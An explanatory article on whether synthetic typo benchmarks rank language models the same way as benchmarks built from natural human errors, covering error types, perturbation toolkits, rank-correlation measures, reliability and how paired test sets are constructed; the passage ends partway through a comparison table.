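# Do synthetic typo benchmarks rank language models the same way as natural-error benchmarks?

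## What natural-error and synthetic typo benchmarks are

A typo benchmark measures how well a language model copes with misspelt input. It takes test items with known answers, introduces errors into the wording, and compares the model's score on the altered items with its score on the originals. The errors can come from a person or from a program. Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, a test of question-answering systems, print one question in three versions:

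- clean: "What has a Lama determined to do?"
- retyped by a person: "WHat has a Lama determied to do?"
- altered by a program: "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?"

Natural noise means errors that arose when a person or a real interface produced that very text. The typist, for example, held the shift key too long and missed an *n*, and a speech recogniser turned the Lama into a llama when someone read the same question aloud. Synthetic noise means errors that a program inserted into clean text, as when the program picked three letters and replaced each with the key to its right.

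Most robustness testing uses synthetic noise, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Its main attraction is that it takes less work to produce than natural errors. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), a catalogue of programs that alter text, reports a median of about 24 microseconds per edit. For comparison, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had three people retype every test sentence for *READIN*, a Chinese benchmark, at a target pace of 40 characters a minute. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) likewise describes texts with naturally occurring misspellings as "difficult to find" and artificial errors as "of unlimited supply".

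So researchers use synthetic errors in place of natural ones, as they did before today's language models. *Towards a single proposal is spelling correction* compared many combinations of correction methods on text with artificial errors, then tested only the best ones on magazine text with genuine misspellings. This process would have missed any combination that did badly on the artificial errors but well on the magazine text. The shortcut is safe only if the candidates rank in roughly the same order on both kinds of error. Choosing a language model by its synthetic typo score relies on the same assumption.

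### From random edits to errors made in place

Typo benchmarks differ in how far they rely on a program to create the errors. In cruder benchmarks, the program edits characters without regard to how people type. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, swap two neighbouring letters inside a word (*noise* becomes *nosie*), shuffle everything between the first and last letters (*nisoe*), or shuffle the whole word (*iones*). They regard the full shuffle as extreme and include it for completeness.

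Keyboard-neighbour edits replace a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, so *noise* might become *noide*. Zhao and colleagues' generator, MulTypo, goes further. It favours long words and the later letters in a word, uses each language's keyboard layout, and transposes two letters only if different hands would type them. The researchers asked people to judge 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a version that ignored the keyboard. English-speaking judges accepted an average of 10.0 MulTypo sentences as natural, against 4.8 of the others. In Arabic, the keyboard rules did not make the typos seem more natural. Even in English, judges rejected a third of the MulTypo sentences, though heavy corruption may partly explain this, since a third of the sentences had a typo rate of 70%. The language models that Zhao and colleagues tested also coped better with MulTypo's errors than with the naive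 ones. They guess that similar typos occur in the models' training text. If so, a benchmark with cruder edits will tend to overstate the harm typos do.

Transplanted errors are real human misspellings that a program inserts into other sentences. Belinkov and Bisk collected theirs from Wikipedia edit histories and language learners' writing, and built a table that pairs each correct word with its recorded misspellings. Their program then replaced every word that had an entry with one of its misspellings, chosen at random if there were several.

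Errors are made in place when a person re-enters a test item and the benchmark keeps the result, so no program is needed to insert them. Some of these errors would be hard to invent. For example, one Chinese typist in READIN abbreviated a phrase meaning "must try hard" to its initials, *y j l*, and the input software turned them into "dose of medicine". Si and colleagues showed judges 160 pairs of sentences, one with a human error of this sort and one in which a program had substituted random homophones. For keyboard input, the judges found the human error more plausible 87.5% of the time. However, the typists were copying sentences they had not written, and neither NoiseQA nor READIN let them correct their slips, so the errors are genuine but their frequency may not match that of ordinary use.

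### The dispute over transplanted errors

Researchers disagree on what to call a real misspelling inserted into a sentence where it did not originally occur. Belinkov and Bisk call it natural because a person made it. Ravichander and colleagues also insert misspellings, taken from a Wikipedia list, but call the result synthetic because the errors are no longer in their original context. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) call it hybrid and use "natural" only for misspellings found in actual data.

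The argument for calling these errors "natural" is based on their form. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of their German misspellings by hand. About 34% followed the sound of the word, as in *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*, and 32% left out a character. Their synthetic edits produce neither kind. A training experiment also supports the label. They tested translation systems on French text with transplanted errors and measured quality by BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. A system trained on clean text scored 17.42. Training on synthetic keyboard typos didn't improve the score (16.86), but training on transplanted errors raised it to 36.00.

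That last figure should be discounted somewhat because the training and test text drew on the same table, which held fewer than three misspellings per word on average, so the system could memorize part of it. Real typists don't draw from a list, which is the first reason to call this kind of test synthetic. The table supplies the misspellings, but the program still determines which words are changed and how often. Belinkov and Bisk's rule changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test text, depending on the language, and made a rare slip as likely as a common one. When people retyped the NoiseQA questions, only 51.6% of the *questions* differed from the original by even one character. The misspellings can also come from different writers and a different kind of text. The Czech ones came from essays by non-native speakers and were inserted into transcripts of TED talks.

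Sperduti and Moreo object that there is no sharp line between natural and synthetic errors, since any misspelling a program generates could also occur naturally. That is true of a single misspelling, but a benchmark score also depends on which words the errors hit, how many there are, and how they cluster. The stricter usage of Ravichander and colleagues is therefore safer for comparing benchmarks. Comparing random edits with transplanted errors can show whether the spelling of the errors matters, but not what happens when people also decide where the errors fall. A reader who meets the phrase "natural noise" in a paper should check whether it includes transplanted errors before using the result.

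### Scores, drops and error rates

The clean score is a model's score on the unaltered items, and the noisy score is its score on the same items with errors in them. The drop is the clean score minus the noisy score, in points. Sperduti and Moreo describe the drop as the most common measure of robustness to misspellings. The relative drop is the drop divided by the clean score.

Ravichander and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, using F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one. BERT scored 84.66 on the clean questions. Its score fell to 81.84 on the retyped questions, a drop of 2.82 points, or 3.3%, and to 73.64 on the questions with program-made keyboard errors, a drop of 11.02 points, or 13.0%.

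It would be a mistake to conclude that synthetic errors are four times as damaging. The program altered far more of the text, and a fair comparison has to take account of the noise level. Two error rates express it. The character error rate is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the clean text into the noisy one, divided by the length of the clean text. The word error rate is the same calculation with words as the units. The Lama question has 33 characters, counting spaces, and 7 words:

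| Version | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retyped by a person | 2 / 33 = 6.1% | 2 / 7 = 28.6% |
| Altered by a program | 3 / 33 = 9.1% | 3 / 7 = 42.9% |

Small changes in how errors are counted change these figures considerably. If the count ignores capitalization, the typist's *WHat* is no longer an error, and the rates for the retyped question fall to 3.0% and 14.3%. Under this definition, a swap such as *nosie* counts as two character edits and a substitution such as *noide* counts as one, although each affects only one word. Some studies report the share of words changed instead of edit counts, which is roughly what MulTypo's typo rate controls.

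### Perturbation toolkits

A perturbation toolkit is software that applies such edits to a whole test set. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers 20 general transformations and 60 task-specific ones. The user chooses a dataset, a model and a list of transformations, and the toolkit creates the altered copies, runs the model on them and reports the change in score. Three of the transformations correspond to steps already described. Typos makes random edits to letters (*Irland*), Keyboard simulates hitting a wrong key (*worf* for *word*), and SpellingError inserts a typical human misspelling (*difinately*). Gui and colleagues tested 95 models and systems on thousands of altered datasets and found that almost all lost accuracy.

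Toolkits made it easy to include synthetic typos in public rankings. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a leaderboard for language systems, used the TextFlint toolkit to compute a robustness score from typographical errors and local paraphrases. By default, half of a model's overall score came from task performance and the other half from robustness, fairness, speed and memory use combined. A model's rank could therefore depend partly on how it handled synthetic typos.

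Dynaboard's robustness score measures how often a model's prediction stays the same after the edit. This differs from the drop in accuracy because an edit can break some answers and accidentally correct others. Tran reports that on a science test of 1,172 questions, swapping easily confused words, such as *off* for *of*, left every model's accuracy nearly unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers. Robustness scores from two studies may therefore not match even if both used identical text.

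The text usually differs too. Three kinds of noise that could all appear as "keyboard typos" in a results table are made differently. Belinkov and Bisk's typos change one letter in every word. Those in NoiseQA change each word with a probability of 25% and use only neighbouring keys in the same row. MulTypo mixes replacements with insertions, deletions and transpositions, at a rate the user sets, and leaves numbers unchanged. Similar synthetic tests are still in use. *Brittlebench* (2026), by Romanou and colleagues, applies program-made changes meant to preserve meaning and reports that scores on widely used tests fall by up to about 21%.

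Tran tries to standardize the definitions with a catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families. Those that need no language model return the same output whenever the text, settings and random seed are the same. Several perturbations produce typing errors. One called "typos" makes character-level edits, "realistic_typos" mixes keyboard slips with common misspellings and phonetic errors, and "typo_paraphrase" has a language model rewrite the text with the sort of typos that people make. Shared definitions would let two laboratories apply the same edit and compare their results, but they would not make the edit natural. Tran tested reproducibility, speed and preservation of meaning, but not resemblance to errors that people made. For the family that includes typos, along with edits such as synonyms and dropped words, a language model acting as judge found that the meaning was preserved in 74%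 of cases. That figure is rough because the test used only six input texts. Still, an edit can change a question's meaning, and a wrong answer is then not evidence that the model is fragile.

### Three kinds of agreement

Two benchmarks can agree in one respect and disagree in another, so it helps to separate three questions.

1. Do they put the models in the same order by noisy score? Someone who has to pick one model needs to know this.
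2. Do they put the drops in the same order? This matters to someone who wants to know which models are fragile, or whether a training method made a model less so.
3. Do they report the same size of drop? A team that must predict how much accuracy it will lose with real users needs this answer.

Suppose that model A scores 90 on clean text and model B scores 80. Errors by real typists lower A's score by 3 points and B's by 1, while errors generated by a program lower A's by 6 and B's by 10. A leads by 87 to 79 on the natural-error benchmark and by 84 to 70 on the synthetic one, so both rank the models in the same order. This agreement is weak evidence, because the clean scores alone would have given that order. The benchmarks disagree about which model loses more points, since A has the larger drop on natural errors and B has the larger drop on synthetic ones. The synthetic benchmark also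 overstates the size of the drop, by a factor of two for A and ten for B. Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho can measure agreement in the order of models and in the order of drops. Drop sizes have to be compared in points, with the same noise level in both benchmarks.

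## How to measure whether two benchmarks agree

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Suppose five models answer three versions of the same questions: one clean, one with errors that typists made, and one with errors that a program inserted. The scores here are invented.

| Model | Clean score | Natural noisy score | Synthetic noisy score | Natural drop | Synthetic drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
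| V | 90 | 86 | 82 | 4 | 8 |
| W | 86 | 85 | 76 | 1 | 10 |
| X | 82 | 79 | 77 | 3 | 5 |
| Y | 78 | 76 | 69 | 2 | 9 |
| Z | 74 | 69 | 67 | 5 | 7 |

Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. It is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, and the two noisy scores agree on the order of every pair except W and X, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical orders, −1 means reversed orders, and unrelated orders average 0. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2, which is 90% here.

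Spearman's rho uses the models' ranks. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

W and X each move by one place, which gives a rho of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because rho squares the differences in rank, a single model that moves many places has a large effect. If V fell from first to last and the others kept their order, tau would be 0.2 and rho would be 0.

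Both formulas assume that no two models have the same score, but small test sets produce many ties. A variant of tau called tau-b corrects for ties. For rho, tied models share the average of their ranks, and the analyst computes an ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks.

Five models are too few for a real study. Of the 120 ways a second benchmark could order them, five give a tau of 0.8 or more with the first, so two unrelated benchmarks would reach that value about 4% of the time. The standard deviation of tau between random orders falls from 0.41 with five models to 0.25 with ten and 0.16 with twenty. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) found that the tau between two popular chatbot benchmarks could range from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were included, and recommends using at least ten.

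### Which quantity to correlate

Tau for the two sets of drops in the table is −0.6. The models whose scores drop most on real typos tend to drop least on synthetic ones, even though tau for the noisy scores is 0.8. (Random orders of five models give −0.6 or lower about 12% of the time, so a real result like this one would be weak evidence.) An analyst therefore has to decide what to correlate before computing anything, and the noisy score and the drop are not the only options.

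The relative drop and the drop in points can rank models differently. V loses 8 points to synthetic errors, which is 8.9% of its clean score, while Z loses 7 points, which is 9.5% of its clean score. On multiple-choice tests, the relative drop needs a correction for guessing. A model that scores 35% on four-option questions is 10 points above chance. If it loses 5 points, its relative drop is 14%, but it has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

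Dynaboard's robustness score is the share of predictions that stay unchanged, whether or not they are right. Ma and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 100 for robustness with an F1 of 32.41, while DeBERTa, the most accurate model, scored 75.70 for robustness with an F1 of 69.54. In question answering, a baseline that returned the entire passage scored 91.61 for robustness with an F1 of 5.99, while DeBERTa scored 90.06 for robustness. Two benchmarks could therefore agree on this measure largely because some models rarely change their answers, right or wrong.

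Effective robustness measures how much better a model does on the noisy items than its clean score would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. To separate robustness from general ability, they took 78 models with no special robustness training and plotted each one's accuracy on a harder test set against its clean accuracy. They rescaled both axes so that accuracies near 0% and 100% would not bunch together, then fitted a line. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the harder set minus the accuracy the line predicts.

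A plain straight line fitted to the natural noisy scores in the table predicts 87.6 for V and 83.3 for W. V scored 86, so its effective robustness is −1.6 points, and W scored 85, which gives +1.7. The line should come from a larger group of ordinary models, since five points are too few to estimate it well.

A model with positive effective robustness is not necessarily a good choice, because a training method can raise effective robustness while lowering both scores. On one set of video frames, models trained against adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among models of one common design, ResNet-50, those trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than the same design without such training. Analysts should therefore report the noisy score alongside effective robustness. Taori and colleagues use ρ for effective robustness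 and τ for the before-and-after gain in accuracy, so neither symbol refers to a rank correlation in their paper.

### Why noisy scores agree so easily

Let *C* be the clean score and *Dn* and *Ds* the natural and synthetic drops. The two noisy scores are then *C* − *Dn* and *C* − *Ds*, and *C* appears in both. If the drops are unrelated to the clean scores, the covariance of the noisy scores is Var *C* + Cov(*Ds*, *Dn*), and each noisy score has a variance of Var *C* plus the variance of its own drop. Their correlation is therefore

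(Var *C* + Cov(*Ds*, *Dn*)) / √((Var *C* + Var *Ds*)(Var *C* + Var *Dn*))

Suppose that clean scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across the models and each kind of drop has a standard deviation of 2. If the drops are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two benchmarks' scores is still 36/40 = 0.90. Even if the drops were perfectly negatively correlated, it would be 32/40 = 0.80. The correlation between scores therefore stays between 0.80 and 1.00, whether or not the drops agree.

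The result depends heavily on which models are in the comparison. This table keeps the drops' standard deviation at 2 points and changes only the spread of clean scores:

| Standard deviation of clean scores | Opposite drops | Unrelated drops | Identical drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 points | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 point | −0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A researcher can thus raise the agreement by adding a few very weak models to the pool, without changing either benchmark. Perlitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in real benchmarks, where, for a given number of models, tau was lower among models next to each other in the ranking than among models drawn at random. The gap grew as the number of models shrank. For someone choosing between two leading models, a high correlation across a broad pool is therefore weak evidence that the benchmarks agree on which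 is better.

A better test is whether the synthetic benchmark predicts the natural one more accurately than the clean score does. In the example with a 6-point spread and unrelated drops, the correlation with the natural noisy score is 6/√40 = 0.95 for the clean score and 0.90 for the synthetic noisy score, so the clean score is the better predictor. The clean score also ranks the five invented models in exactly the same order as the natural benchmark, while the synthetic benchmark does not. A study that reports a high correlation between noisy scores without this comparison has not shown that its synthetic errors are useful.

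The formula assumes that drops are unrelated to clean scores, which often won't be true. If stronger models lose fewer points to both kinds of error, noisy scores on the two benchmarks spread out further and agree even more. The drops also correlate with each other because both depend on general ability. Effective robustness helps because it removes the part of the noisy score that the clean score predicts.

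### When drops look alike by accident

Correlating the drops avoids the problem with noisy scores but creates the opposite problem, because both drops are measured from the same clean score. If lucky guesses put a model's clean score a point above its true level, its natural and synthetic drops will both be a point too large. Unlucky guesses make both too small. Across many models, this shared error alone makes the two drops positively correlated.

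The effect can be large. Suppose all models have the same true drops, so any differences between their measured drops come from error. Suppose also that the clean, natural and synthetic scores have independent errors, each with variance *v*. Each measured drop contains two of these errors, so its variance is 2*v*. Both drops share the clean score's error, so their covariance is *v*. Their correlation is therefore *v*/(2*v*) = 0.5.

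Using the same questions for all three versions removes some error, because an easy set of questions raises all three scores and the subtraction cancels the effect. It does not remove luck specific to one wording. Tran found that a trivial word swap changed about fifty of each model's 1,172 answers. If each change was equally likely to help or hurt, this luck would make the score vary by about 0.6 points (the square root of 50, divided by 1,172). That matters little when drops differ between models by 5 points, but a great deal when they differ by 1.

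The analyst can fix this by splitting the items at random into two halves, then computing the natural drop on one half and the synthetic drop on the other, each with that half's own clean score. The two drops then have no measured score in common. Halving the test makes each drop noisier, and any single split is arbitrary, so the analyst should repeat the calculation over many random splits and average the results. The analyst should also split the items when comparing effective robustness, because the clean score is used in the prediction for both benchmarks.

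Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, correlated the accuracy drops of 21 image classifiers on synthetic and natural test sets. They chose the plain drop because industry generally measures robustness that way. Both drops are calculated from the same accuracy on ordinary images (clean accuracy), so sampling error in that figure shifts both drops together and can inflate their correlation. A larger test set would reduce that problem but not a related one. If two difficult test sets push every model down to roughly the same score, each drop is roughly the clean accuracy minus a constant, and the drops correlate almost perfectly. Laugros and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They warn that drops are comparable only between models with similar clean accuracy, and they report that their models met this condition.

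### The ceiling set by reliability

A low correlation between drops may mean that the benchmarks measure different things, or only that one of them measures badly. Reliability separates these explanations. It is the correlation that a benchmark would have with itself if someone redrew its items, which equals the share of the variance between models that comes from real differences. If the errors of two benchmarks are independent,

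expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Since the true correlation is at most 1, the ceiling on the observed correlation is the square root of the product of the two benchmarks' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the ceiling is √0.40 = 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.60 looks mediocre but would indicate nearly perfect agreement, because 0.60/0.63 is about 0.95. A single study can exceed the ceiling by chance, or because the benchmarks share a clean score, which breaks the assumption of independent errors.

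Values this low are realistic for typo benchmarks. Suppose again that true drops have a standard deviation of 2 points, a variance of 4, and that errors in the text change the correctness of one answer in ten. On 250 items, each measured drop has a standard error of about 2 points, so the reliability is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. On 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1 point and the reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Natural errors cost more to collect, so the natural benchmark will usually be the smaller one. If it has 250 items and the synthetic benchmark has 1,000, the ceiling is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63. Making the synthetic benchmark endlessly larger would raise the ceiling only to √0.5 = 0.71.

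The noisy scores from the same 250 items are much more reliable than the drops. At an accuracy of 80%, a score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, or an error variance of 6.4. If the true noisy scores have a variance of 40, as in the earlier example with a 6-point spread, their reliability is about 40/46.4 = 0.86. Most of that true variance comes from differences in clean scores. Computing the drop removes those differences but leaves much of the error, so a test set can be large enough to rank models by noisy score and still be too small to rank them by drop.

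To estimate the reliability of a drop, the analyst can split the items in half, compute each model's drop in each half, and correlate the two sets. The correlation *r* is the reliability of a half-length test, and 2*r*/(1 + *r*) converts it to the full length. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.33, the reliability of the whole is about 0.5. If the benchmarks are compared using separate halves, the ceiling should be calculated from the half-length reliabilities. When reliability is close to zero, dividing by the ceiling gives wildly unstable results, and the analyst can conclude only that the test has too few items.

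### How earlier studies compared benchmarks

The closest precedent outside typo research is *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021). Liu, Lee and colleagues trained and tested 20 question-answering approaches on each of 32 benchmarks, then used tau to measure how similarly the benchmarks ranked the approaches. As a rough guide, they considered a tau above 0.8 high. Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, tau ranged from 0.69 to 0.94, although the questions came from different sources and tested different skills.

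Those figures are for whole scores and come from a very broad pool of approaches, which scored between 64.9% and 89.1% on SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension. Such a wide spread makes high agreement easier to reach. The study also retrained every approach for every benchmark, so it compares methods of building systems, whereas a typo comparison normally runs the same trained model on both versions of a test.

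Its experiments with program-generated benchmarks are more relevant to typos. In one, the passages were random lists of words, and each question was a scrambled copy of the words around the answer. This benchmark ranked the older approaches, which had no pre-training on large amounts of text, much as SQuAD did, but it failed to do so for the pre-trained ones. Replacing the random words with real Wikipedia passages did not help, as tau among the pre-trained approaches was −0.19. A second synthetic benchmark, which required some knowledge of how words and facts relate, agreed with SQuAD for both groups. A synthetic benchmark can therefore rank one generation of models well and fail on the next, so old evidence that synthetic typos rank models correctly may not carry over to new models.

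Some benchmarks could not rank the approaches. On the bAbI tasks, short puzzles that a program generates from a simulated world, most approaches scored either near 100% or near chance. Typo benchmarks risk the same result when the noise level is so low that no model's score drops or so high that every model fails. ReCoRD excludes every question that one strong older model answered correctly. Its ranking agreed with SQuAD's for approaches better than that model but not for weaker ones. A typo benchmark that keeps only the edits that fool a particular model could likewise agree with other benchmarks on stronger models but not on weaker ones.

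Perlitz and colleagues studied how benchmarks are compared, using more than 40 of them. They found that a new benchmark can look good or bad depending on which benchmark it is compared with. AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, had a tau of 0.82 with a leaderboard based on human votes and 0.57 with MT-Bench, a test of conversation, though all three supposedly measure similar abilities. The researchers recommend averaging several reference benchmarks, drawing at least ten models at random from the full range, and reporting agreement separately for broad and narrow groups of models. Combining these recommendations cut the standard deviation of the agreement results from 0.31 to 0.10. For typos, random sampling from the full range makes tau more stable, but it also brings in the large differences in clean score that inflate agreement on noisy scores, so the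 results for narrow groups are the ones to look at.

They also object to fixed thresholds. Some studies call agreement high at 0.7 and others at 0.8, often regardless of the coefficient. Across their benchmarks, the Pearson correlation was about 0.2 higher than tau, and by their fitted line a tau of 0.8 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.90. In the earlier example, completely unrelated drops gave a Pearson correlation of 0.90, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.71 if scores are normally distributed. That example would pass a threshold of 0.8 for Pearson or 0.7 for tau.

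Perlitz and colleagues accept a benchmark if its agreement with the reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other benchmarks, rather than using a fixed threshold. A typo study can rarely apply this test because there are too few natural typo benchmarks to estimate the average and standard deviation. It can make two other comparisons instead. The synthetic scores must agree with the natural scores more closely than the clean scores do. If a second group of people retypes the same items, the agreement between the two natural versions is the most that a synthetic version could reasonably achieve.

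## Building natural and synthetic versions of the same test

All of these comparisons need paired test sets, meaning clean, natural and synthetic versions of the same items with the same correct answers. The clean version usually comes from an existing benchmark. Which errors the other two contain depends on how researchers build them.

### Retyping

The most direct way to get natural typos is to have people retype the test. Ravichander and colleagues started from XQuAD, a set of 1,190 English questions about Wikipedia passages, with professional translations into ten other languages. Three people retyped the English questions but not the passages, because in practice a user types the question and the system already has the passage.

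The typists could see the original question but not their own typing. Hiding their typing stopped them from correcting slips, and showing them the original removed errors of ignorance, such as not knowing how to spell a name. Ravichander and colleagues also read 150 real questions from Yahoo! Answers and counted 124 misspellings, excluding deliberate ones like *thanx*. They judged only 31 of these to be typing slips. The writers could have intended the other 93, which included 55 apostrophe errors such as *its* for *it's*. Retyping therefore captures the kind of error that made up a quarter of this sample and misses most of the rest.

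Si and colleagues had people retype four Chinese test sets totaling 10,518 items. The tasks were judging whether two customer-service questions mean the same thing, answering questions about a passage, turning questions into database queries, and translating news into English. Chinese typists usually enter Pinyin, which spells the sound of a word in Latin letters, and then pick the word from a list that the input software suggests. The suggestions and their order vary between programs, so three people typed each item, each with a different program (Microsoft, QQ or Sogou). In a sample of 240 entries, 56% of the errors came from picking the wrong word and 44% from typing the wrong Pinyin. Wrong picks often replace a whole word, so a program that swaps single characters will rarely reproduce them.

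In trial runs, some typists checked their work and fixed their mistakes. Si and colleagues wanted a stress test with many errors, so they banned corrections and made people redo work typed much more slowly than 40 characters a minute. Both rules push the error rate above that of ordinary typing. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the speed rule may not match how people type, and that they did not cover phones or tablets.

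With three typed versions of each item, an analyst can also measure how closely two natural versions agree. For READIN, this estimate of agreement will be slightly low because the typists also used different software.

### Speech and translation

People also speak their questions, and a speech recogniser transcribes them. Ravichander and colleagues had three people read the XQuAD questions aloud for the natural version and used a text-to-speech program for the synthetic one. Google's recogniser transcribed both, so in principle only the voice differed.

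The human and synthetic voices differed in accent too. The synthetic voice was American and the recogniser was tuned for American English, while two of the human readers were Indian and one was Russian. The recogniser got 31% of words wrong with the human readers and 17% with the synthetic voice. When Ravichander and colleagues tried eight synthetic voices with four accents, every question-answering model did best with an American voice. Accent may therefore explain part of the gap between human and synthetic speech.

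Speech recognisers also tend to leave out punctuation, which changes the format of a question but not its words. Deleting punctuation alone from the clean questions lowered BERT's F1 by 5.1 points. An analyst therefore needs a clean version that also lacks punctuation to tell how much of the drop on transcribed questions comes from wrong words.

Si and colleagues chose ten speakers from different parts of China for their varied accents. The speakers recorded on their own phones with some background noise, and three from different dialect groups read each item. The speech recogniser sometimes replaced an unusual phrase with a more common one that sounded similar. In one database question, "8 cylinders or" became "eight Hong Kong goods". A typo generator would not make this kind of error, because every word in the result is spelt correctly.

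For translation, Ravichander and colleagues imagined a user who asks a question in another language and a system that translates it into English. For the natural version, they ran XQuAD's professional translations through Google's translation service, which gave ten sets of 1,190 questions. For the synthetic version, they used back-translation, translating the English questions into German and back with the open-source program MarianNMT. This comparison is less clean than the one for speech because the synthetic version changed both the human translator, who was replaced by a machine, and the translation program. A difference in score could come from either change. Ravichander and colleagues also point out that the natural questions were originally written in English, so they may be phrased differently from questions that a Thai or Hindi speaker would write.

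### Edit histories

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, avoided the need for typists by using changes that Wikipedia editors had already made. They worked with nine reading-comprehension datasets whose passages come from Wikipedia:

1. Collect every revision of each article in the test, and compare each revision with the one before it.
2. Keep the paragraphs that an editor modified, provided both versions are longer than 500 characters. Treat the earlier version as the original and the later one as the perturbed version.
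3. Look for the test's passages among the originals. If a passage appears more than once, choose one occurrence at random.
4. Replace the passage with its perturbed version, leaving the questions and answers unchanged.
5. Keep a question only if all its recorded answers still appear in the new passage, and build a matching clean set from the same passages and questions.

These changes are natural, since a person made them in that very text, but many are not typos. Wu and colleagues sorted samples of the edits by purpose. Copy editing and elaboration were the most common, and the rest included updated facts, reorganised text and vandalism. The later revision always counts as the perturbed one, so when an editor fixes a misspelling, the typo is in the "original" passage and the correct spelling is in the "perturbed" one. The edits are also in the passage rather than the question. A drop in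 performance on these sets therefore reflects a model's sensitivity to rewriting more than how it copes with a user's typing.

Wu and colleagues also made smaller challenge sets from items that BERT and similar models failed after the edit. One has 234 questions about 184 passages. These sets are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor basis for ranking because, as with ReCoRD, the items were chosen using particular models' results.

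### Transplanted errors

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, also used Wikipedia's edit history, but took single words from it. They inspected 320,000 pages and paired words that editors removed with words they added. They kept a pair in their dictionary, WikiTypo, if the two spellings differed by one inserted, deleted or substituted character, had no special characters and were at least two characters long. The dictionary has 9,370 entries for English, and between 3,300 (Hindi) and 15,000 (German) for the other five languages. To make a noisy item, a program replaces randomly chosen words with their recorded misspellings, up to a fifth of the words and at most four.

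The one-character rule admits some edits that are not typos. In one of their French examples, *veux* becomes *veut*, another form of the same verb, and in a German one, *hören* ("hear") becomes *hörten* ("heard"). Zhao and colleagues, who later used the dictionary, note that it also contains words replaced by others with a different meaning. The rule also excludes typos that swap two letters, because a swap counts as two edits.

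Ravichander and colleagues filtered misspellings for NoiseQA in almost the opposite way, aiming to keep only typing slips. They began with 4,518 pairs from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. They kept errors with a missing letter, an extra letter, two swapped letters or a letter from a neighbouring key, then discarded any that sounded like the correct word, which left 1,742. On 100 misspellings they had labelled by hand, the filter agreed with the labels 83% of the time. Under the two sets of rules, *adn* qualifies only for NoiseQA's list and *warrenty* only for WikiTypo. Two benchmarks can therefore both use real misspellings from Wikipedia and contain quite different errors.

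Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used WikiTypo for two of their three datasets, XNLI and SNIPS. In XNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in SNIPS, it identifies what a user's command is meant to do. In the third dataset, WikiANN, it finds the names of people, places and organisations. Most words in WikiANN are names, and the edit history has few misspellings of names, so the researchers used a program that simulates keyboard errors instead. Their average drop over all three tasks therefore mixes transplanted and synthetic errors. Comparing the tasks would not separate the effects of the two kinds of error, because the tasks differ in much more than their errors. The SNIPS commands in languages other than English are also machine translations, so even the clean version may contain mistakes.

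### Programs

NoiseQA's keyboard program treats all words and letters alike, and its only edit is to substitute a neighbouring key. MulTypo chooses words, letters and types of error with different probabilities. Given a text of *n* words and a typo rate *r*, it works as follows:

1. Set the number of typos to *r* × *n*, rounded to the nearest whole number.
2. Give each word a weight equal to the square root of its length, so that a 12-letter word is twice as likely to be chosen as a 3-letter one.
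3. Draw a word. If it has only one character or contains a number, in digits or in words, draw another.
4. Draw a type of error: an extra letter with a probability of 15.25%, or a wrong letter, a missing letter or a swap of two neighbouring letters with a probability of 28.25% each.
5. Draw a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights in between rise evenly.
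6. Make the edit. Wrong and extra letters come from the keys directly to the left or right, and a swap requires letters that different hands would type. A swap can involve the space after a word, as when *der Teile* becomes *de rTeile*.
7. If the edit is invalid or leaves the word unchanged, try another type of error on the same word.
8. Halve the word's weight and return to step 3, until the text has enough typos or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

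With a typo rate of 40%, the seven-word Lama question would get three typos, and *determined* would have roughly a one-in-four chance of getting the first one. MulTypo could not produce NoiseQA's typo *yo* for *to*, because it never changes the first letter of a word.

As a rough check on both programs, the table compares the types of the 31 slips in the Yahoo! Answers sample with each program's settings. MulTypo's settings are the probabilities before it replaces any invalid edits.

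| Type of slip | Real questions | MulTypo | NoiseQA's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing letter | 32% | 28% | 0% |
| Swapped letters | 29% | 28% | 0% |
| Extra letter | 16% | 15% | 0% |
| Wrong letter | 10% | 28% | 100% |
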